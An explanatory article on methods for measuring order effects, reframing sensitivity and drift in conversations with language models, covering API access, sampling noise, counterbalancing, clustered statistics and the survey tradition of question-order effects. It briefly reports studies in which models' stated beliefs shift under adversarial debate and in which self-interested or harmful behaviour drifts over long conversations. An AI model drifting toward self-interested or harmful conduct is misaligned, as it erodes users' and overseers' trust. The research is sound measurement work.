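# Order effects, reframing and drift in long conversations with language models: how to study them from the outside

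## How a conversation with a language model works and what outsiders can observe

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a great deal of it, and a chat assistant is such a model set up to write one side of a conversation. Its answer to a question depends on both the question and the earlier conversation, including which facts came up, their order, their wording and who stated them. Researchers can study this dependence without looking inside the model by running several controlled versions of a conversation and comparing the replies.

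Suppose a user describes a 58-year-old man with chest pain to a model over four messages, and asks for the most likely diagnosis after each one. The man had a viral infection two weeks ago, the pain eases when he leans forward, and a blood test shows raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. If the blood test comes straight after the chest pain, the model may well answer "heart attack" and may keep that diagnosis in its later replies. If the blood test comes last, the model may already have suggested inflammation around the heart, and the test then looks like a sign that the inflammation has reached the muscle. Both conversations contain the same four facts, but the first may end with advice to look for a blocked artery and the second with advice to treat inflammation.

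Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, split 1,050 published case reports into single observations and gave these to nine models, one per turn. After each observation, the model could wait or name one of ten candidate diagnoses, and naming one ended the trial. The researchers then shuffled the observations that came before the point at which the evidence settled the diagnosis. The outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model.

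That range overstates the effect of order alone. It includes pairs in which the model answered in one version but never in the other. More seriously, it includes pairs in which the model answered early in both versions, after receiving different facts. When both versions continued until the model had enough evidence, eight of the nine models still ended with different outcomes in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, nearly always answered too soon to be compared in this way. Laboratory results seem particularly harmful when they appear early. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* that these results triggered premature answers even when the model was told to wait, and lowered accuracy by up to 23.3%.

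### What the model receives at each turn

A language model has no memory of the earlier turns in a conversation, so the software has to supply them each time. When the user sends a message, the software labels every message so far with its sender's role and feeds the whole record to the model, which writes the next message. The software adds that message to the record and sends everything again at the next turn. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. Both companies can also store the conversation themselves so that developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier text as input.

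There are three main roles. A *system* message carries instructions from whoever built the application, such as to answer briefly or act as a tutor. A *user* message comes from the person, and an *assistant* message comes from the model. System instructions normally come first, but with recent models Anthropic also lets developers insert them partway through a conversation, where they have the same authority. A turn is one message from one party. The history of a reply is all the system instructions, user messages and model replies that come before it.

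So an early turn can affect a later reply only through the record that the software sends. This is convenient for researchers because they can edit the record.

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the largest number of tokens that a single request can hold. For OpenAI's models, this limit covers the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before replying. When a conversation outgrows the window, some of it has to be left out, and the user may not learn which parts.

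### One history, many replies

A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

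If only two tokens are possible, with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the history plus the part of the reply already written.

The same conversation history can lead to many different replies, each with its own probability, written p(reply | history), where the bar means "given". Together, these probabilities form the response distribution. Outsiders usually estimate it by sending the same history many times and counting the replies. If 70 of 100 runs end in "yes", the estimated probability of "yes" is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05.

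Random sampling also means that two orders of the same facts can produce different replies by chance. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of conversations in which users disclose personal matters, reordered the disclosures while keeping their average depth, their greatest depth and the position of the deepest one unchanged. For conversations that moved from shallow to deep, only 5 of 416 comparisons showed a significant difference. The median difference between reordered versions was 0.0079, the same as between independent runs of the same version. Order effects therefore don't appear in every long conversation, and a difference between two single transcripts is weak evidence that order matters.

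In this notation, the three phenomena correspond to three different changes to the history. An order effect is a change in the response distribution caused by rearranging the same contents, so that p(reply | A, B, question) differs from p(reply | B, A, question). Reframing sensitivity is a change in the response distribution caused by rewording meant to leave the question the same. Drift is a change over turns, relative to a stated reference, that the content of the conversation does not justify.

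*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a fresh-context baseline, p(y | x, ∅), the distribution of answers y to a question x with nothing before it, with p(y | x, c), the distribution after some accumulated context c. After ten rounds of debate with another model that argued for the opposite side, GPT-5's stated beliefs on moral dilemmas and safety queries had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Such a shift is drift only if the arguments were not good enough to warrant it, and comparing the two distributions is not enough to determine that.

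### Four kinds of outside access

How much of this a researcher can measure depends on how they access the model. In a consumer app, they can send messages, read the replies and open new chats to try different orders or wordings. They usually cannot see the system instructions, set the temperature or be sure which version of the model is answering. The advantage is realism, since they are testing the product that people use.

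A programming interface (API) that returns text lets a researcher control the inputs by writing the system instructions, choosing a named model and sending exactly the same history repeatedly. Small API conventions can still spoil an experiment. For example, Anthropic merges consecutive messages from the same role into a single turn, so a researcher who sends two facts as consecutive user messages has in effect sent them together.

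Some interfaces also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms called "logprobs". For a yes/no question, one request then gives the probability of each answer without sampling error, instead of an estimate from a hundred runs. Fewer commercial models now offer this access. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message that rejects requests for logprobs from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts neither a custom temperature nor requests for logprobs.

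Reasoning also changes what a token probability means. When Feng and colleagues switched reasoning on, they measured the probabilities of the ten diagnoses after the model had written its reasoning. In the six Qwen models, the top candidate's average lead was at least 99.3 percentage points, although most of the diagnoses these models submitted were wrong. These probabilities describe only the last step of one line of reasoning, so researchers still have to run the model many times to find out how often it reaches each answer.

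Finally, an interface may let the researcher write the assistant's earlier turns. Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages need not come from its model Claude. A researcher can therefore insert things the model never said, such as a mistake it did not make or an opinion it did not express, and observe the effect on the next reply. However, Anthropic's models after Claude 4.5 reject prefilling, which means writing the start of the current reply for the model.

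Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, shows what the fullest outside access makes possible. He used 22 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and asked them pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" He wrote the first answer himself, Yes in one version and No in the other, and checked that the two conversations differed in exactly that one token. Then he read the log-odds of the second answer, ℓ = log p(Yes) − log p(No). The difference between the two versions, which he calls the coupling, is

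κ = ℓ(second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer No)

A positive κ means that the first answer makes the same answer to the second question more likely. If the probability of a second Yes is 0.5 after a No, a coupling of κ = 1 raises it to 0.73 after a Yes. Armstrong also examines the models' internals, but κ can be calculated without access to them.

Having one of these kinds of access does not guarantee having the others. A developer can rebuild a conversation with GPT-6 Astra from user and assistant messages but cannot get token probabilities. An open-weight model offers every kind of access, but it may not be the model that the public uses.

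### What a product may hide

The notation p(reply | history) assumes that the researcher knows the history, which is often false for a finished product. Geng and colleagues point to the spread of persistent memory, which carries information from one conversation into later ones. With memory on, a new chat may not give a fresh-context baseline, because the history may include notes from earlier chats that the researcher does not see.

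A second problem in long conversations is compaction, in which software replaces older turns with a shorter version so that the record fits the context window. In October 2026, OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default in its Agents API, a service for building systems that carry out long tasks. If a researcher places a fact at turn 3, by turn 40 the model may receive only a summary that loses the original wording and perhaps the order.

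A product may also route requests between models, sending easy questions to a fast one and hard questions to a slower one. The evidence among the sources here is thin. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer mentions in passing that ChatGPT sends some requests to a "non-thinking" model. If ChatGPT does this, rewording a question could change the reply by changing which model writes it, and from outside this would look the same as sensitivity to reframing.

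A provider can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company replaced that model in August, October and November 2026. Models with more specific names can change too. In September OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, kept both names, and advised developers to rerun their evaluations. An experiment that collects one condition in the first week of a month and the other in the last week therefore risks comparing two different models. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used a hosted model to rewrite medical cases in patients' own words, and published the rewritten texts because a new run would not reproduce them exactly.

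Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with because it affects programming interfaces too. Anthropic's interface leaves the text of the reasoning blank unless the developer requests a summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that, with the earlier reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the software discarded the reasoning after each turn. Newer models can carry it forward in encrypted form, and OpenAI warns that edits to the history affect it. An assistant turn generated by the model may come with hidden reasoning that a turn written by a researcher lacks, so two histories with identical visible text can differ in what the model receives.

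### Why methods for studying people fit, and where they stop fitting

Survey researchers and experimental psychologists work under similar limits. They can observe people's answers but not their opinions, and they learned long ago that answers shift with the order and wording of the questions. Geng and colleagues measure only what they can observe, because people's statements and actions can both diverge from their beliefs, and the same may be true of models. In *When Dialogue Becomes Dangerous*, the psychologist John Rust (2026) proposes varying sequences, roles and constraints in dialogue, as social scientists do with people.

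Some tests of human judgement can be given to language models almost unchanged. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used one with GPT-4o and a Claude model. The models estimated how probable a claim was at the outset, how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, and how probable the claim was given the evidence. Both models' estimates differed substantially depending on whether they were asked about the evidence first or last. Rewording one scenario, which also swapped the order in which a man and a woman appeared, had no detectable effect on the final probabilities.

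Unlike a survey respondent, a model can start again from the same history as often as the researcher likes. Survey researchers can't ask a person question A before question B, erase the interview from their memory, and then ask B before A, so they have to split respondents into random groups, and part of any difference between the groups comes from the people in them. With a model, researchers can also copy a conversation at turn 8, change one message in the copy and let both versions continue, which is called branching. Feng and colleagues used copies to measure which diagnosis a model favoured at a given turn without disturbing the original conversation.

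A thousand restarts of a conversation with one model are a thousand draws from one distribution, and should not be counted as a thousand respondents. They measure how that model replies to that history, but not how another model would reply, or how the same model would reply to a slightly different history. Outsiders also can't rerun any conversation with a model once the company withdraws it, if the company never released the model's files. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms.

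## How to compare two versions of a conversation

Suppose a researcher suspects that the model diagnoses a heart attack in the man with chest pain because his blood test result appears early in the conversation. The researcher can run two versions of the conversation, one with the result in the second message and one with it in the fourth, and ask for a diagnosis at the end of both. If the diagnoses differ, the cause may be the order of the facts, chance, or some other difference between the versions.

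### The basic experiment

The researcher starts by choosing the probe, the fixed question that ends both versions. An open question such as "What do you think is wrong?" produces paragraphs that someone has to interpret. A closed question such as "Which of these ten diagnoses is most likely? Reply with its name only" produces replies that a program can count, though the list may suggest a diagnosis the model would not otherwise have given.

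The next step is to fix the history. Both versions need the same model, settings and system instructions, and the same wording for each fact. The researcher can either let the model write the assistant's earlier turns anew in each run or script them. If the model writes them, its replies will differ between versions along with the order of the facts, so the comparison shows what reordering does in ordinary use. Scripted turns, such as "Noted" after each fact, isolate the effect of order, but few real conversations look like that.

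The researcher then changes only where the blood test appears in the conversation. If the version with the late test also calls the troponin "slightly" raised, the two versions differ in both order and wording, and no later analysis can separate the two effects.

Finally, the researcher runs each version many times. Suppose the model answers "heart attack" in 70% of runs of the early version and "inflammation" in the rest. Two runs of that same version will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), although nothing has changed. This is the noise floor. If pₖ is the probability of reply k in one version and qₖ its probability in the other, then

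disagreement within a version = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

disagreement between versions = 1 − Σₖ pₖqₖ

and the disagreement between versions exceeds the average disagreement within them by ½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)². If the late version gives "heart attack" in only 30% of runs, replies from the two versions disagree 58% of the time. The noise floor accounts for 42 points of that, and the order for 16.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice on decisions such as investing savings in a friend's startup. They stated the odds either as a 60% chance of a good outcome or as a 40% chance of not getting one. Each model answered each version three times with yes, no or uncertain. Answers to the same version disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons and answers to different versions in 34.32%, so changing the wording raised disagreement by about 27 percentage points.

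### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the token with the highest score. In theory, the same history then always produces the same reply, so the noise floor should have been zero.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to how servers do arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions. The reply a user gets therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may change too.

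The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

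Researchers who run open-weight models on their own machines can use such routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that also accepts a random seed for each request, so that runs above temperature 0 are repeatable. This mode is about 34% slower on average. A repeatable run is still only one draw from the response distribution, so it cannot show how often the model gives each answer.

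Temperature 0 also hides how far a probability has moved. A drop in the probability of "heart attack" from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the top answer unchanged, so the experiment shows no effect, while a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the answer every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends token probabilities or averaging over repeats instead.

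In long conversations, small differences can grow. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) compared a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same task. At temperature 0, the gap was 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini when the whole task came in one message, but around 30 points when the same information arrived over several turns. Part of the larger gap may come from the simulated user, a second model whose messages also varied. Either way, a noise floor measured on single questions is too low for a multi-turn experiment, so researchers need to measure it on conversations of the length they are studying.

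### Designs with one version or both

In a between-subject design, each subject gets one version, while in a within-subject design, each subject gets both. With a language model, it is useful to treat the item, meaning the medical case or dilemma being discussed, as the subject. With 40 cases, a between-subject design gives 20 the early blood test and the other 20 the late one, while a within-subject design uses both versions of all 40.

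The within-subject design is usually better because some cases lead to "heart attack" in any order, and comparing each case with itself removes those differences. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are an item's scores in the two versions. If the variances are equal and the correlation between the scores is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. With people, this design carries the risk that subjects remember the earlier version. Zhang and colleagues avoided that risk by sending each wording as a separate query. A between-subject design still makes sense in a consumer product whose memory the researcher cannot turn off, with a separate account for each conversation.

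Sending the two versions in a random, mixed order spreads unforeseen differences between runs over both versions. For example, the provider might change something between Monday's runs and Tuesday's. Server instances can also differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between them.

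A factorial design tests every combination of two or more changes. A researcher might vary both where the blood test appears (early or late) and whether the model is instructed to wait for all the results, which gives four versions. Suppose that without the instruction, the model answers too soon in 60% of early-test conversations and 40% of late-test ones, and with it, in 30% and 28%. The order effect is 20 percentage points without the instruction and 2 with it. The 18-point difference between these effects is called an interaction, and two separate experiments on order and instructions would have missed it.

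In a design with four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average order effect, so measuring the interaction with equal precision takes about four times as many items. The number of versions also grows quickly as factors are added. The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues crossed 240 scenarios with four probabilities and three wordings, which came to 2,880 prompts for each model.

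### Counterbalancing and the Latin square

Some items, such as the answer options in a probe, have to be put in an order even when the researcher isn't studying its effect. If the probe offers "A: heart attack" and "B: inflammation", the model may pick whichever diagnosis is labelled A. Counterbalancing means giving each diagnosis the label A equally often, so that a preference for the label adds equally to both.

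With several topics in one conversation, counterbalancing takes more planning. Suppose a researcher wants a model's views on tax, housing and crime, all in the same conversation. A Latin square is an arrangement in which every topic appears once in every position:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | tax | housing | crime |
| Order 2 | housing | crime | tax |
| Order 3 | crime | tax | housing |

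If the model's replies get shorter or more cautious as the conversation goes on, the change affects all three topics equally. But the square does not balance which topic comes directly before which. Crime comes just before tax in orders 2 and 3 and never just before housing. If discussing crime makes the model's next answer harsher, this affects tax in two of the three orders and housing in none, and the researcher may conclude that the model has harsh views on tax.

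Adding the three reversed orders (crime–housing–tax, tax–crime–housing and housing–tax–crime) makes each topic directly precede each of the others twice. For four topics, one well-chosen Latin square is enough: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB contain every direct pair exactly once. These designs balance only immediate neighbours. If a discussion of crime affects the answer two topics later, or has an effect only when it follows a discussion of housing, the researcher needs more of the possible orders. Ten topics have 3,628,800 orders, so in practice researchers draw a random sample of them.

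### Branches and throwaway probes

Studies of people have a harder version of this problem. In a crossover study of two painkillers, half the patients take drug A for a month and then drug B, while the other half take them in the reverse order. Each patient serves as their own comparison. The first drug may still be working when the second month begins, so researchers usually leave a gap without either drug, called a washout. A washout doesn't help when the first treatment has a permanent effect, such as teaching the patient something.

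Branching removes this kind of carryover. Two branches copied from the same turn share everything up to that point, and neither includes anything that happens in the other afterward, so no washout is needed. For this to work, memory between chats has to be off, and both branches need to carry forward the same hidden reasoning.

Branching cannot replace counterbalancing when the study is about the order of topics within a conversation. It also doesn't add starting conversations, so a hundred branches from one conversation all share its quirks. If that conversation included an early misunderstanding, the branches may show only how the model behaves after it. Using 50 starting conversations with two branches from each supports a much more general conclusion.

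Copies also let a researcher take measurements without changing the original conversation. Suppose the researcher wants to know the model's leading diagnosis after every message. Asking in the main conversation adds the question and answer to its history, and a model that has written "heart attack" at turn 4 may be more likely to write it again at turn 6. Instead, the researcher can copy the conversation after each message, ask the question in the copy, save the answer and delete the copy. The answer shows what the model would have said if asked at that point, which is not always consistent with what it would have done without the question.

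The researcher can test whether asking the probe question changes the conversation by leaving the probe in the main line of some conversations and comparing their endings with those of conversations without it.

### How many independent observations there are

A large number of conversations can make a result look more certain than it is. In an invented experiment, a model can agree or disagree with each of 40 statements. The researcher runs each statement 10 times in each of two orders, which makes 800 conversations. The model agrees in 62% of the conversations with one order and 54% of those with the other.

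If all 800 conversations were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 400) = 0.035

and the 95% interval would be 8 points plus or minus 6.8, which excludes zero. But ten runs of one item say a lot about that item and nothing about the other 39. To draw a conclusion about items of this kind in general, the researcher has to treat the item as the unit. They compute the difference between the two orders for each item, which gives 40 numbers, and look at how much those numbers vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.30, because order raises agreement a great deal on some items and lowers it on others. The standard error is then 0.30 / √40 = 0.047, and the interval is 8 points plus or minus 9.6. This includes zero.

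The 800 conversations are about as informative here as 430 independent ones, an effective sample size of 430. The effective sample size is often a much smaller fraction of the total. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of how earlier verdicts affect later ones, estimated that 8,387 measurements were as informative as about 870 independent ones. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

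*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from asking the same question again and noise from the choice of questions. Someone who cares only about these 40 statements can ignore the second kind, and the narrower interval of plus or minus 6.8 is then about right, or even slightly too wide. The data are fairly good evidence that order matters for these statements, but weaker evidence that it raises agreement on statements in general.

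More repeats would not help much. Running each order 20 times would double the experiment to 1,600 conversations but leave the interval at plus or minus 8.2 points or wider. Using the 800 extra conversations for 40 new items instead would narrow it to about plus or minus 6.7 points, if the new items varied as much as the old ones.

A clustered bootstrap gives a similar interval without assuming a particular shape for the data. A program draws 40 items at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and takes all 20 conversations for each item drawn. It computes the difference between the orders, then repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Each item's conversations have to stay together, along with any paraphrases of the item. Kaplan had another model write six paraphrases of most of his questions and still counted the question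 as the unit.

Resampling does not make up for a shortage of items. *IBBench-Light* (2026) uses 20,000 resamples of only 12 base tasks. It also shows how the result changes when any one task is left out, a sensible check with so few tasks. The main alternative to resampling is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each item its own baseline. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that the simple form of this model assumes the same degree of similarity within every group, which may be false. In an order experiment, the regression should also let the size of the order effect vary by item, or it may repeat the mistake of the naive interval.

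Order may have an effect even when the interval includes zero. In the invented experiment, the true difference could be as large as 17 points. Kaplan reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. That is about 13 points in the invented experiment, and reliably detecting a difference of 8 points would take about 110 items. Researchers can do this calculation before they start, using a small pilot to estimate the standard deviation.

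### Many comparisons and plans made in advance

A researcher can easily make 20 comparisons by changing the wording, model or probe. If no effect exists and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

Holm's method is a common correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 3, the next below 0.05 / 2 and the last below 0.05. Once one p-value misses its threshold, that result and all later ones count as not significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first result is significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison the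 user ran. Correcting only for the comparisons reported in the paper would make the correction too weak.

Before collecting the data, the researcher writes down the probe, the main comparison, the number of items and repeats, the rules for excluding replies and the statistical test. Others can then check which comparisons the researcher chose in advance. Posting the plan publicly with a date is called preregistration. Kaplan fixed the main comparison before each experiment and labelled later analyses exploratory, but he did not set his threshold for "no effect" in advance.

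A promising pilot result needs a new test. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and he pursued the two that showed the clearest changes. One of them, self-interested behaviour, changed by about 18 points in the preliminary run but by 12 points on newly written questions. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select a result because it was large, since luck helped to make it large. Zhang and colleagues tried out their robustness tests on two scenarios in each subject area and used eight others for the results.

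### Recording versions and handling unreadable replies

For every conversation, researchers should save the full request and response, the date, the settings and the most specific model name available. Kaplan cites a case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name was the same. When only a general name is available, researchers can rerun a few unchanged histories at the start and end of the study. If the replies have shifted by more than the noise floor, the model or the software around it has probably changed.

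Researchers can also use saved requests to check which settings they sent. Zhang and colleagues report using temperature 0 for all seven models in their main evaluation, including GPT-5. But according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. This discrepancy doesn't affect the noise floor of 7.12%, which comes from three other models.

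Some replies will not fit the categories, because the model refuses, says that it depends, or runs out of tokens before it answers. Leaving these replies out can create or hide an effect. Suppose that one version yields 60 yeses and 40 noes in 100 runs, and the other yields 50 yeses, 30 noes and 20 unreadable replies. Without the unreadable replies, the versions look alike, at 60% and 62.5% yes. Counting all 20 as noes gives the second version 50% yes, and counting them all as yeses gives it 70%. The data are therefore compatible with a 10-point difference in either direction, and that is the range to report. In Temkit's study, between 6.3% and 9.7% of replies were unreadable, depending on the condition.

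Asking again until the model gives a readable answer has a similar drawback, because it replaces hesitant replies with decisive ones. Kaplan allowed up to three more attempts when a model used all its tokens without answering, and reported those cases separately. Giving hesitation its own category also helps. In the main evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, 98.1% of the changes in advice were moves into or out of "uncertain", so a program that accepted only yes and no would have discarded nearly all of them.

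## Question order: the survey tradition and its tests on language models

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Clinton got 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore got 68% when his came first and 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, found a less obvious regularity in the same poll, which has since become a test for language models.

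### What counts as a question-order effect

For two yes/no questions A and B, the order effect on A is

p(yes to A | A comes second) − p(yes to A | A comes first)

and the order effect on B is the same difference for B. In the poll, these effects were +7 points for Clinton and −8 for Gore. When the subject is a language model, the first-place rate is the fresh-context baseline.

The order of the answer options can change the answer even to a single question asked on its own. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 Gallup telephone experiments and found mainly recency effects, meaning that people favoured the option they heard last.

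A question-order effect also differs from the effect of learning something new. In the example of the man with chest pain, every message adds a fact, and a sensible doctor changes the diagnosis when the blood test results arrive. A question about Gore gives no information about Clinton and adds only what the respondent thought and said in answering it.

Real surveys can blur this distinction. In 1999 Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Many respondents knew little about either man, so the interviewer first explained that Rose faced charges of gambling on games and Jackson of taking money to lose the World Series. Support for each player was about 12 points lower when he came second. By then respondents had both answered a question about the other player and heard the charges against him, and we can't separate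 these two influences using the poll's results.

### Assimilation and contrast

Assimilation means that the answer to a later question moves toward the answer to an earlier one, and contrast means that it moves away. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described both patterns in surveys in 1981 and called assimilation a consistency effect. David Moore's 2002 review of Gallup's experiments added two patterns, one in which each item is rated higher when it is asked about second and one in which each is rated lower. The percentages below come from Wang and Busemeyer and exclude people who answered neither yes nor no, so the Clinton and Gore figures are higher than the published ones.

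| Pattern | Questions | First person or group: asked first → second | Other person or group: asked first → second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Clinton honest? Is Gore? | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? Is Bob Dole? | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? And the reverse? | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% |
| Subtractive | Should Rose be eligible? Should Jackson? | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% |

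Moore attributed the Clinton and Gore result to the general belief that the two men were alike. Gingrich and Dole were both Republican leaders, yet the comparison pushed their ratings further apart. It is hard to predict from the topic alone which pattern a pair of questions will produce.

Some of the largest effects come from a sense of fairness. Stark et al. describe a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first said whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. Other effects depend on what the earlier question brings to mind. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country, compared with 88% when the question immediately followed one about President George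 W. Bush's performance. The effect can also go in the opposite direction. CBS News reports that people who have just accepted abortion in specific circumstances are less willing to approve of it in general.

Many pairs of questions show no detectable order effect. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and found no evidence that order changed the answers.

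An order effect may also depend on how the respondent answered the earlier question. In the 1948 experiment, only people who had just said that Russia should admit American reporters were under pressure to let Russian ones in. Survey researchers can't assign people their first answers, so they have difficulty separating the effect of an answer from the traits of the people who give it. With a language model, a researcher can write either answer into the conversation history.

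### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer started from a theory of judgement that uses the rules for calculating probabilities from quantum physics, where measuring one property of a particle can change the result of measuring another. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) stress that this research isn't concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer.

The simplest version represents a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. Each question has two perpendicular lines, one for yes and one for no. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's line. Once the person has answered, the arrow lies along the line for that answer, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from this new position.

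Suppose the yes lines of questions A and B are at an angle θ to each other. After a yes to A, the arrow lies along A's yes line, so the probability of a no to B is sin²θ. After a no to A, the arrow lies at a right angle to A's yes line, so the probability of a yes to B is also sin²θ. The two answers therefore disagree with probability sin²θ, whatever the answer to A. The same calculation applies when B is asked first.

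Wang and Busemeyer give an example with an angle of 45° and an arrow that sets the probability of a yes at 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each is asked about first. Both probabilities drop to 0.50 when each is asked about second. Order has a large effect on both ratings, but the two answers disagree half the time in either order.

The result also holds in spaces with more dimensions. Let P be the operation that projects the arrow onto yes to A, Q the one that projects it onto yes to B, and I the operation that leaves it alone. With A first, the probability of disagreement depends on the arrow only through

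P(I − Q)P + (I − P)Q(I − P) = P + Q − PQ − QP

The right-hand side stays the same when P and Q trade places, so the probability of disagreement is the same with B first. This is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". The imbalance q measures any departure from it:

q = p(answers disagree | A first) − p(answers disagree | B first)

Ordinary probability theory doesn't force q to be zero, because the two probabilities describe different groups of people. Among people in the Clinton and Gore poll who answered yes or no to both questions, a person's two answers differed with probability 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other.

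Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and two laboratory experiments. The equality held closely. The equality implies that if "yes to A, no to B" becomes more common when A comes first, "no to A, yes to B" must become less common by the same amount. Across the 70 surveys, the correlation between these two changes was −0.82, against a predicted −1.

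This impressed psychologists because the theory predicts an exact value in advance and has no parameter that could be adjusted to fit the data. Wang and Busemeyer also argued that standard Bayesian and Markov models, which use ordinary probability, can produce order effects but don't generally satisfy the equality. A review, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, still describes the equality as a signature of quantum-like structure.

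The baseball poll violates the equality, with q = 0.151, more than five standard errors from zero. Wang and Busemeyer explain this by pointing out that their derivation assumes only the earlier answer changes the context, whereas in this poll the interviewer also supplied information. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the information could just as well count as part of each question. The poll would then consist of two long questions with no added information, and the equality should hold. If the theory's supporters can decide where a question begins after seeing the prediction fail, the prediction is less strict than it looks.

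The QQ equality is also only one consequence of the theory. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives stricter equations from the theory's simplest version and gives an example of data that satisfy the equality but not these equations. Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, show that a more general kind of quantum measurement can violate the equality. A violation therefore rules out the standard model but not every quantum-like one.

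### Repetition produces the same equality

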